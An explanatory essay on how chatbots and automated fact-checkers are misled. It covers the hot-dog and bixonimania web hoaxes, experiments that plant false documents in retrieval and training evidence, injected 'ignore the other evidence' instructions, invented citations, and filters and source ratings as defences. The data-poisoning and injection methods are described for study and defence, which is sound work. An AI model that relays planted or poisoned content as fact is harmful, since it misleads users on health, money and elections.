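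Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic is good enough to help a judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, decided whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model judged the solution. The critic made the judge more accurate in three of five pairings, mainly by helping it reject wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and it didn't help. Judges in those pairings also checked the solution less often when there was a critic, and summarised the disagreement as if it were testimony.

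Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers say, and these tasks had no hidden text. But the result plausibly applies to omissions too. If both debaters are copies of one model and that model doesn't recognise an important passage, neither will quote it. The judge may then take the opponent's silence as a sign that there was nothing to find, which is worse than having no opponent and staying suspicious.

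The judge may not use the missing evidence even when it comes out. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied language models that gave one-sided verdicts on claims with evidence on both sides. In one test, each model first had to list the evidence for and against the claim. On most of these claims, the models listed the counter-evidence and then ruled against it. Two freely available models did this less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37, apparently because they did not list the counter-evidence in the other cases.

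A debate can also reach the right verdict but leave the judge with a false impression about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that accurate statements and a correct verdict don't determine what else a transcript conveys. For example, a debate could correctly establish that a man has never lost a game of chess but leave the judge unaware that he has never played.

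### When the text itself is false

A verified quotation is one that appears in the text. In the experiments, there was no need to check whether the text itself was accurate, because the questions were about the stories, and a story can't be wrong about what happens in it. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well judges worked out what a text says.

If the hidden text were an encyclopedia containing the hoax article that credited Alan MacMasters with inventing the toaster, the debater who denied this would have nothing to quote. The other debater could quote a whole biography, and the software would mark every line as verified. A good judge would choose the false answer, even if both debaters were more skilful.

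Khan and colleagues expect useful versions of debate to rely on verifiable evidence, such as quotations from trusted sources. Somebody then has to decide which sources to trust. Debaters could argue about that too, but only if the rules allow evidence from outside the text. For example, quotations from the newspapers that printed Guttenberg's eleventh name would not have revealed that the name came from Wikipedia.

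## A hot-dog contest and an invented disease on the open web

The debaters in those experiments could quote the story but couldn't add to it. On the open web, anyone can publish a page that a chatbot may find and use in its answer. In the first half of 2026, a journalist and a medical researcher each described what happened after they put false pages online to see whether chatbots would repeat them. The journalist invented a contest, and the researcher invented a disease.

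### The South Dakota championship

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent about 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing the results of the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which never took place. Some of the others on his list were real reporters who had agreed to appear, and he made up the rest.

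In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Google and ChatGPT were presenting his ranking as fact within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) names ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) as the systems that repeated it. Anthropic's Claude did not. Claude may have judged the page unreliable or may not have found it, so this doesn't show that Claude is more careful.

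A support checker would have passed the false answers. The page names Germain as the best, so it entails the claim even under the strict definition. Lenient judging therefore can't explain this error, although it partly explained the one in GopherCite's answer about Red Bull.

The answer needed only a small change to be true as well as supported. "On his own website, Thomas Germain ranks himself first" is accurate and gives readers a reason to doubt the ranking. Germain points out that people who reach his site through an ordinary search can see whose site it is. AI answers sometimes include a link, but he says few people click on it. He says Google's traffic to other sites has fallen by as much as 70% for some kinds of search since AI Overviews began.

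Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. According to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026), the false ranking still appeared in AI Overviews on 24 February. A day later, an anonymous reader commenting under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quoted xAI's chatbot Grok as calling the article deliberately fake. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the answer is plausible because news sites had reported the hoax by then and Grok could have found their articles.

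Germain had also written a page about the traffic police who were best at hula-hooping, using officers he had made up. After the BBC published his story, his interviewer at Scientific American searched for the subject while they were recording, and AI Overviews described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who used hoops to direct traffic. Exposing the hot-dog page had evidently not fixed the general problem.

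Companies do the same thing for money. Germain cites a study of searches for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. He also found health answers that drew on a fake study a company had put online. A company would probably rank itself first whether or not it was the best, so the ranking is almost no evidence that it is, even though a support checker would accept the citation.

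### Two papers about pink eyelids

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information from the web gets into language models. In early 2024 her team began writing about "bixonimania", a condition that supposedly discolours the eyelids of people exposed to blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team published two blog posts and two papers. The papers went on Preprints.org, where researchers post studies before peer review.

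*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that diagnoses the disease from photographs. *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a trial in which people sat under a blue lamp for up to 12 hours a day. The authors and patients are all fictitious. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser" and is one of many clues the team left.

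| Part of the paper | Diagnosis paper (26 April 2024) | Trial paper (6 May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Presents the disease as real | Presents the disease as real, but mentions skin types "Q and Z" |
| Main text | States that "this entire paper is made up" | Describes "fifty made-up individuals" |
| Conclusion or discussion | Refers to the disease's "fictional nature" | Presents the disease as real |
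| Funding | A Sideshow Bob foundation, for "advanced trickery" | The same foundation |
| Acknowledgements | Ross Geller from *Friends*, and a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise | Two characters from the comedy *Silicon Valley* |

Some clues require a little knowledge to spot. The trial paper cites a skin scale that runs from I to VI, so it has no type Q or Z. Both papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. The trial's abstract mentions fifty participants divided into two groups, but its table lists fifty in each group.

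Whether a support checker would detect the hoax depends on how much of the diagnosis paper it reads. It should accept the claim "bixonimania is a rare disorder of the eyelids" if it reads only the abstract, but reject it after reading the whole paper, which does not support saying that the disorder exists. Many checkers work from a short passage, and GopherCite's reward model was given only the quotation.

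Reading further helps less with the trial paper. The participants are made up, so a careful checker should reject the claim that blue light changed the eyelids of fifty people. But nothing in the paper reveals that the disease is also invented. A checker could reasonably decide that the paper supports "bixonimania is a recently identified condition", even though a person who read about the invented participants would stop trusting the rest of the paper.

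### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine, which bases its account on a report in *Nature*, dates the first false answers to April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some questions named bixonimania, and others described discoloured eyelids and blue light without naming a disease.

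Copilot's and Gemini's April answers can't have come from the trial paper, which did not exist until May. The diagnosis paper appeared only on 26 April, so unless they answered in the last few days of the month, they must have relied on the blog posts, the first of which dates from March. They probably found the posts by searching the web, since developers take months to train and release a model. The April answers are therefore better evidence about web search than about the effect of training data, which Osmanovic Thunström had set out to demonstrate.

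*Smithsonian* doesn't report whether any of these answers cited a source, which affects whether they would pass a support check. If Gemini gave its explanation without a citation, the answer fails Rashkin and colleagues' test, because there is no passage for a reader to compare it with. A later answer that made the same false claim but cited the abstract of the diagnosis paper would pass.

Osmanovic Thunström describes her own tests in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. When she reported pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. She ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. The chatbots then suggested several other conditions, including hyperpigmentation, before eventually suggesting bixonimania. A patient with sore eyes would therefore have received several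 sensible suggestions before the false one, but someone who had already seen the name and asked what it meant could get the false description at once.

### From the preprint to a medical journal

In November 2024 the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (dark circles around the eyes). Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light. They cited the trial paper and said further research on the mechanism was under way.

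The abstract of the trial paper supports most of this. It presents bixonimania as recently identified pigmentation around the eyes and suggests that blue light causes it. But the paper only calls for further research and doesn't mention any in progress. A strict checker would flag only the statement about research, so the invented disease would remain after the wording was corrected.

Banchhor and colleagues had some reason to find the idea plausible. Their patients with mild dark circles averaged about 3.1 hours of screen time, and those with severe ones averaged 6.6 hours. But only 11 patients had severe dark circles, and screen time may be correlated with other causes, such as lack of sleep. These figures aren't evidence for a separate disease, and the study doesn't report diagnosing anyone with bixonimania.

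The *Cureus* article states that bixonimania is an emerging form of melanosis. The jokes, including the made-up participants, appear only in the trial paper it cites. If someone then cited the article for bixonimania, a support checker would accept the citation no matter how much of the article it read. To discover the problem, someone would have to follow the reference to the trial paper and read past the abstract, much as Wikipedia's editors had to ask where a newspaper got the minister's eleventh name.

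Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal's article made language models treat the disease as more credible. That is likely if developers or search engines favour peer-reviewed journals, but she does not compare answers from before and after the article appeared.

Peer review is also a poor guarantee when the journal has a weak record. Ernst (2026), in *Cureus is a very strange journal*, cites a report that Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index, has removed *Cureus* from its list of journals after earlier putting it on hold over article quality. The journal has retracted about 125 papers since Springer Nature bought it in late 2022. A reader who knew this should have trusted the sentence on bixonimania less than the same sentence in a more careful journal.

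*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it and a week before *Nature* reported the experiment. On 10 April 2026, Preprints.org withdrew the trial paper, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), for fabricated content. A checker that looks up the current status of its sources could now reject both, but one that works from copies made in 2025 would still accept them.

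### Topics with only one source

Osmanovic Thunström's tests show how much competition from other pages matters. Doctors have written a lot about pink eyelids, so a question about the symptom brings up conjunctivitis and allergies. But in April 2024, hardly anyone outside her team had written the word "bixonimania", so a search for it could return only pages that presented the disease as real.

Germain's contest was similar. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that search interest in technology journalists eating hot dogs was a flat line, which made the topic easy for one page to dominate. Most safeguards that compare sources need at least two accounts. When there is only one, a program that looks for conflicts finds none, and one that searches for contrary evidence, as DREAM does, also finds nothing, so the supporting page is the only evidence, however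 weak it is.

A reader can still learn from the absence of other pages, as with the claim about half a million sharks. A real contest between reporters from several newsrooms would probably have left other traces, such as an announcement or a competitor's photographs, so finding none is a good reason to doubt it took place.

The lack of other sources would be a much weaker reason to doubt a disease that a doctor first described last month, because hardly anybody else would have had time to write about it. Rejecting every claim with a single source would have stopped the chatbots from repeating both hoaxes, but it would also mean rejecting every new discovery until a second team wrote about it. Reporting such a claim as one unreviewed paper's finding would at least warn the reader without rejecting new discoveries.

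A verifier could also have looked up the trial paper's references. The paper cites articles from 2023 with "bixonimania" in their titles, although the team didn't start publishing about the disease until 2024. Those articles presumably don't exist, and failing to find them would have been a much stronger reason for doubt than the lack of coverage alone.

Counting sources would have been misleading. By May 2024 there were two papers and two blog posts about bixonimania, all by the same team, and the diagnosis paper cited a page on the team's own blog under the label "Fictional Reference". As evidence, the four publications counted for about as much as one. The *Cureus* article looked more independent because its authors had no connection with the hoax, but its statement about the disease came from the trial paper.

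Controlling a chatbot's answers on a topic becomes harder once other people have written about it. After Germain's story came out, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page naming herself champion of a later contest in Paris. A chatbot still named Germain as the champion. He suspects this was because his own page had been joined by others, including his BBC article and several blog posts. If so, the article exposing his contest as fake may have helped keep him as the chatbot's answer. More coverage corrects an error only if the system uses what the new pages report rather than just counting how often a name appears.

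Germain recommends relying on AI answers for common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, and checking the original source for products, local businesses, recent news and anything to do with health or money. This is sensible, though common knowledge includes popular myths. Opening the link may also help little when a topic has only one source. Readers of Germain's page would at least have seen whose it was, but the *Cureus* article would have seemed credible because it was a hospital study by three dermatologists.

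### Sites with an undisclosed interest

A page can also mislead readers about who is behind it without containing anything false. For example, a political party could run a website that looks like a town's newspaper, and a chatbot could cite it in an answer about an election. Such an answer could reach many people, since roughly 25% of American adults use chatbots every day, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026).

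The site may report a council vote accurately, but readers don't know about its interest. They would discount a claim on a candidate's own website, but may trust the same claim in what appears to be the town's newspaper.

The newspaper with a likelihood ratio of 12 raised a reader's estimate from 30% to 84%. If the party's site would print a damaging claim about an opponent 90% of the time when the claim is true and 45% of the time when it is false, its ratio is 2, and the estimate should rise only to about 46%. A reader who mistakes the site for the newspaper ends up far too confident, even if the claim is true.

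Such a site can also mislead readers even if every article is accurate, by reporting one party's scandals and ignoring the other's. A reader couldn't detect this from the cited article or a support check, and would have to look at the site's other coverage or find out who runs it.

Foreign state-controlled media have a similar interest, and chatbots sometimes cite them. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, compared chatbots with search engines on false foreign narratives. The chatbots failed less often, but the comparison is rough. A chatbot failed if it repeated the false story or didn't challenge a false premise, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

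AI answers in that test cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them. This suggests that a chatbot can cite such a site without presenting its story as true, so the share of answers that cite such sites is not an error rate.

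## Contaminated evidence in controlled tests and the value of checking the source

Germain's hot-dog contest and the invented eyelid disease show that a few false pages can mislead a chatbot. They don't show how much worse a fact-checker gets as false evidence accumulates, because nobody can hold the rest of the live web constant. Researchers can measure this in a controlled test by keeping the claims and correct verdicts fixed and changing only the documents.

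### One, two or three false documents

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, ran such a test with 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. People had confirmed whether each claim was true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. A fact-checking program received three documents about each claim. The researchers then replaced one, two or all three with documents that pointed to a wrong verdict.

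They tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, with four methods each. The first method only asks the model for a verdict. RAFTS has the model write arguments for and against the claim before deciding, SAFE splits the claim into separate facts, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose exactly the right verdict when given the kind of false document that did the most damage on average, one that reads like an ordinary report but gets a decisive fact wrong.

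| Method | No false documents | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| RAFTS | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| SAFE | 49.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| STEEL | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

Random guessing among the six verdicts would be right about 17% of the time. With three false documents, three of the four methods did worse than that, so the model was mostly following the documents, as a support checker is meant to do. Once no genuine document is left, the model can find the right verdict only from what it learned in training or by noticing that a document is implausible.

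The results with one false document are more informative, because two genuine ones remain. Accuracy still fell by 11.5 to 42.5 percentage points. Each false document replaced a genuine one, and some of the loss may have occurred because the genuine one was the only document that settled the claim.

RAFTS fell furthest, from 51.7% to 9.2%. But Wang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives partial credit for near misses, such as 75% for answering "mostly true" when the right verdict is "true". On that score, RAFTS fell only from 82.5 to 61.4, which suggests that it often settled on a middle verdict such as "half true". A middle verdict is understandable when one document contradicts two others, and a method that builds a case for each side may give the false document as much weight as the two genuine ones together. That verdict would still be enough for someone who only wants to make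 a true claim look doubtful.

Some of the other false documents contained an instruction to ignore the rest of the evidence. When two of the three documents did, GPT-5.4 with STEEL was right 53.3% of the time, about as often as with none. When two documents contained a factual error instead, it was right only 17.1% of the time. This fits Schlichtkrull's argument that defences against hidden instructions don't protect a system from false content.

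An earlier experiment found the same decline as false evidence accumulates. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), reports that claims labeled Not Enough Info in FEVER were especially vulnerable in that experiment. That makes sense because those claims have no genuine evidence to counter the false evidence.

### False evidence during training

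Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, contaminated the evidence at an earlier stage, before training a fact-checking program. They trained the program on claims, the correct verdicts and sentences retrieved from a large collection of web reports. They had added five false sentences to the collection for every training claim. These made up 3.1% of the collection for the RAWFC dataset and 7.4% for LIAR-RAW.

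The false sentences made up as much as 35.2% of the retrieved evidence. The program collected the ten closest sentences for each LIAR-RAW training claim, and on average about 3.5 of them were false. That share is far higher than 7.4% because each false sentence was about a particular claim, while most of the 627,000 genuine sentences were about something else.

The researchers measured the program's verdicts with F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure:

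F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a program labels 50 claims false and is right about 30 of them, so its precision is 60%. If there are 75 false claims altogether, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 0.48. When a dataset has several labels, researchers usually average the labels' F1 scores.

In the worst case, contamination cut F1 on LIAR-RAW from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative drop of 46.9%. That figure comes from a single training run, but averages over five runs fell by 48 to 50%. On RAWFC, the averages fell by only about 7%. RAWFC has three labels instead of six, so evidence has to shift a verdict further to make it wrong. It also had less than half as much contamination.

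The researchers put false sentences only into the training evidence and tested the program with clean evidence, so the drop in these figures doesn't show what happens when a working fact-checker retrieves false pages. The training data included true claims, correctly labeled "true", next to sentences that denied them. The program presumably learned to use evidence badly and continued to do so when the evidence was good. Cleaning up the collection after training would therefore not repair the program.

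### Removing sentences that don't fit

Qazi and colleagues also propose a filter called GLAD. It takes the 20 sentences closest to the claim, gives each a suspicion score and passes on the ten with the lowest scores. Half the score depends on how much a sentence differs in meaning from the other 19, which GLAD estimates from the numerical representations the retriever already uses. For the other half, GLAD sorts the sentences into three groups by the words they share, treats the largest group as genuine, and penalises sentences that are far from it or belong to a small group.

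The filter removed 70 to 86% of the false sentences, but discarding ten of the 20 at random would have removed about half. The filter also improved the verdicts. In one comparison on LIAR-RAW, it raised average F1 from 0.133 to 0.239, compared with 0.266 without contamination. When there was no false evidence, it changed F1 by at most 0.012, so an operator could leave it on all the time. An older filter, RAGDefender, removed only 27 to 38% of the false sentences. Another, TrustRAG, removed 54 to 72% and matched GLAD's F1 in one of four comparisons.

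Neither half of GLAD's score measures truth. The filter relies on most of the retrieved sentences being genuine and similar to one another. If nine newspapers print a false eleventh name for a minister and a news agency prints the correct list, the agency's list is the outlier. In April 2024, most pages about bixonimania would have been hoax pages. Qazi and colleagues tested GLAD only against text written without knowledge of the filter. They say the most urgent next step is to test it against an attacker who knows about the filter.

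### Citations with no document

Someone who can't get a page into the collection can still add a source's name to a claim. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* with FalseCite, a dataset of 82,000 false claims from FEVER and a set of science questions. Each claim appears in three versions: alone, with an invented citation chosen at random, and with an invented citation that suits the topic. One version cites experts at PopCulture.com for the claim that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998. The model receives only the source's name, without an article.

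Without a citation, 24.0% of GPT-4o-mini's responses contained false information. This rose to 63.6% with a random citation and 61.0% with a suitable one. The rates also rose for two smaller models. Mistral-7B's rate went from 34.6% to 53.3% with a random citation and 45.8% with a suitable one, and Falcon-7B's went from 62.5% to 77.9% and 70.8%, respectively.

The size of these effects is uncertain because another model, GPT-4.1, judged the responses, and its accuracy on a separate test of the same skill was 75.2%. It had no web access, so it couldn't check whether a publication had made a statement, but it marked some responses as false because the citation was obviously implausible. Because random citations are more often implausible, some of the increase may come from the judge rejecting the citation rather than from the model accepting the claim. That might also explain why random citations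 had a larger effect than suitable ones.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) reports a more complicated pattern in seven mostly newer models. Adding a citation raised the error rate in all seven, averaged over true and false claims. The highest error rates were for true claims with invented citations, which raised errors by 3.2 to 22.3 percentage points. On false claims, however, invented citations lowered the error rate in three of the models, by 6.5 to 13.9 points. The citations may have made those three models more likely to reject claims, whether true or false.

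A writer can invent a citation for a false claim as easily as for a true one, so a model that recognised an invented citation would reach the same verdict on the claim whether or not the citation was included.

### Sixty misleading documents

Detecting an unreliable document is useful only if it changes what the model does. Schlichtkrull tested this with 60 fictional scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each scenario, a model doing research for a user has found a document and must answer yes or no to whether it should pass the document on. One document advertises a cryptocurrency trading service with returns of 8 to 12% a month, which would multiply an investor's money by 2.5 to 3.9 in a year.

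He gave each of 19 models the document alone, then with a fact-check, a warning about the source, or both. The table shows how often the models passed the document on.

| Help given | Lowest of 19 models | Average | Highest of 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 88% | 98.3% |
| Fact-check | 3.3% | 39% | 76.7% |
| Source warning | 0% | 15% | 50.0% |
| Both | 0% | 5% | 31.7% |

These are large improvements, but Schlichtkrull gave the models a sentence refuting each document and a critical description of its source, so they didn't have to find either themselves. All 60 documents were misleading, so every fact-check and warning was correct. A model that answered no whenever it saw the words "source warning" would have had a perfect score, the same as a model that had weighed the reasons.

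The experiment therefore shows that most of these models heed correct warnings, but not that they can produce such warnings or recognise a mistaken one. Testing these abilities would require harmless documents, some with unjustified warnings. The lack of harmless documents also makes it hard to compare models. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 relayed 78.3% of the documents, and the largest relayed 95.0%. Schlichtkrull takes such results as a sign that larger models aren't necessarily better at judging sources, but the small model may just refuse more often.

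Real warnings are sometimes wrong. Schlichtkrull himself notes that the best automated fact-checkers get only 60 to 65% of real-world claims right. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 documents, 50 of them misleading, and a program flags 80% of the misleading ones and 10% of the sound ones. If the agent obeyed every warning, it would block 40 misleading documents and 95 sound ones. The other ten misleading documents would carry no warning, which might make them seem safer than if there had been no check.

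The figures without help should also be interpreted carefully, because any yes counted as a failure, even though a research assistant might reasonably forward a doubtful document with a caution.

Results also varied by subject, with models passing on claims from an average of 99.5% of the charity documents and 71.4% of the finance documents. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten healthcare documents but accepted all ten about charities. It may have had enough medical information to identify the health claims as wrong, whereas a fake charity's appeal can read exactly like a real one. Schlichtkrull cites US Federal Trade Commission advice to find out who is behind an appeal and to search for where its photographs came from.

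Source criticism requires an investigator to look outside the document to find out who produced it, how they could know, what they stand to gain and whether anyone else reports the same thing. Schlichtkrull cites research in which even experts did no better than chance at detecting malicious intent from the text alone. Programs have the same difficulty because generated text can imitate a trustworthy style. It is also good practice to show readers the evidence for a judgement about a source. In earlier work, Schlichtkrull showed that a program can collect such evidence about a publisher and give it to a model.

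General advice to be sceptical seems to help much less than a warning about the particular source. Grok 3 passed on 91.7% of the documents with a plain prompt and 65.0% with the instructions used on the social network X, which include advice not to trust sources blindly. When Schlichtkrull removed that advice, the figure rose only to 70.0%, a difference of three documents. Adding a warning about the particular source to the plain prompt cut the figure from 91.7% to 10.0%.

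### Independent sources and copies

Corroboration means finding another source that reports the same thing. Two sources are independent if, given whether the claim is true, one source's report doesn't change the probability of the other's. A reader can multiply their likelihood ratios only if they are independent in this sense.

Suppose a claim is 10% likely to be true, and two local newspapers would each print it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Two independent reports would each multiply the odds by 6, raising the estimate to 80%. If the second newspaper copied the first, its report would add no evidence, and the estimate would rise only to 40%.

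The estimate would stay at 40% even if ten newspapers had copied the same report. A program that treated the ten as independent would multiply the odds by 6 ten times and get more than six million to one.

Readers often don't know whether a newspaper copied. Let c be the probability that the second newspaper simply reprints whatever the first one prints. Once the first report has appeared, the likelihood ratio for the second is

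(c + (1 − c) × 0.6) ÷ (c + (1 − c) × 0.1)

If c is 10%, this ratio is about 3.4, and two reports make the claim 69% likely instead of 80%. If c is 50%, the ratio is about 1.45 and the claim is only 49% likely. A moderate suspicion of copying therefore removes most of the value of the second report.

Newspapers that don't copy each other can also lack independence, because two reporters who interview the same witness or read the same press release will repeat the same mistake.

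Some systems try to account for this. To collect evidence for *GPE*, Wang and colleagues used a program instructed to avoid retellings of the same original report. The model that proposed verdicts had to consider whether sources were independent, not just count them. Their data also link 11,313 pieces of evidence to 4,120 publishers. These links show when two passages come from the same publisher, but not necessarily when one publisher has copied another without credit.

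### Outvoting false passages

Some defences are designed to keep false passages from deciding the answer even when a few get through. In the simplest version, a model answers the question separately from each of ten passages, and the most common answer is used. Because each passage is read on its own, a false one can't affect how the model interprets the others.

If three of ten passages are false and the seven genuine ones all contain the right answer, the right answer wins seven votes to three. But genuine passages are often on topic without answering the question. If only four of the seven contain the right answer, it wins four to three, and replacing one of those four with another false passage would reverse the result.

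Schlichtkrull describes a more elaborate defence that Xiang and colleagues published in 2024. It guarantees that false passages can't obscure the information in genuine ones, unless the search results contain only false passages. He points out that the model may still base its answer on the false passages, so the answer could still be wrong.

A vote among passages is reliable only if the number of false passages is limited and enough genuine ones contain the right answer. Limiting false passages is hard on the open web, where someone who has published one page can usually publish ten. Giving each publisher one vote would help, since setting up ten convincing publishers is harder than writing ten pages. But newspapers that copied from one another would still get separate votes. Even honest publishers can outvote a correct source, for example when a train time has changed and most pages still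 give the old one.

### Credible sources and supported answers

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured how credible chat assistants' sources were and how well those sources supported the answers. They chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war between Russia and Ukraine, and local issues. They put each claim to four assistants in six ways, sometimes as a user who wanted to check it and sometimes as one who believed it.

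The credibility ratings came mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. A language model split each answer into factual statements and judged whether the cited sources supported them. It then repeated the check using only the credible sources.

| Assistant | Rated sources that were credible | Rated sources that were not credible | Statements with support from any cited source | Statements with support from credible sources |
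|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |

Perplexity did best on every measure, but the other assistants' scores for credibility and support sometimes diverged. A user choosing among them by only one of these scores could easily pick the wrong one. GPT-5 had the lowest share of credible sources but the second-highest rate of support, while Qwen Chat had the second-highest share of credible sources but the lowest rate of support.

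Subtracting the last column from the one before it doesn't give the share of statements that rest only on weaker sources. On health questions, 77.3% of Qwen Chat's statements had support from some source, but 80.8% had support from credible ones, which would be impossible if both figures covered the same statements and the judge were consistent.

The assistants rarely cited poorly rated sources, but a user may still encounter one quite often. GPT-5 gave about 20 sources per answer, and it cited at least one disinformation site in 15% of its conversations. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited disinformation sources about 130 times, and roughly three-quarters of those citations were to outlets linked to Russian propaganda. When Qwen Chat cited a non-credible source, such sources supported about 60% of the factual statements in the answer.

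GPT-5 sometimes switched to a slower "thinking" mode, and 85.8% of its rated sources in those conversations were credible, compared with 69.8% in the others. The switching was automatic, so the two groups of conversations may have involved different kinds of questions, and the gap isn't firm evidence that thinking longer improves the choice of sources.

The audit probably overstates how well assistants handle new rumours. Fact-checkers had already published articles about all 100 claims, and about 89% of the conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited a fact-checking site. The credibility scores also leave out unrated sites. A new site set up to spread one false story would usually be unrated, so citing it would not lower an assistant's score.

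### Source ratings are claims too

A rating that a site is credible is itself a claim, and a program that relies on it is using the rating company as a source. If that company must also be checked, checking sources may only move the problem from the page to the rater. Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings involve judgements about reliability and political orientation, which may reflect regional or cultural biases. Schlichtkrull cites a study in which journalists rated claims from male sources as more credible than claims from female ones, and expects such biases to affect fact-checking datasets.

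A rating does need evidence, as the objection says, but people can test one without trusting the rater. Suppose an auditor takes 200 old reports from highly rated sites and 200 from poorly rated ones, all on matters that election counts or court records have since settled. If 4% of the first group and 30% of the second are wrong, the ratings contain information about accuracy, whatever the rater's politics. The auditor still relies on records, but they can corroborate the ratings independently because neither the sites nor the rater produced them.

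Such a test covers only past reports that somebody could verify. Schlichtkrull notes that some financial fraudsters build a reputation for honesty before they exploit it. A website could similarly report 199 council votes accurately and lie about the one that affects its owner. Its record on the other votes is good evidence about its routine reporting, but to decide whether to trust it on that one, a reader needs to look at earlier cases in which the owner had something to gain.
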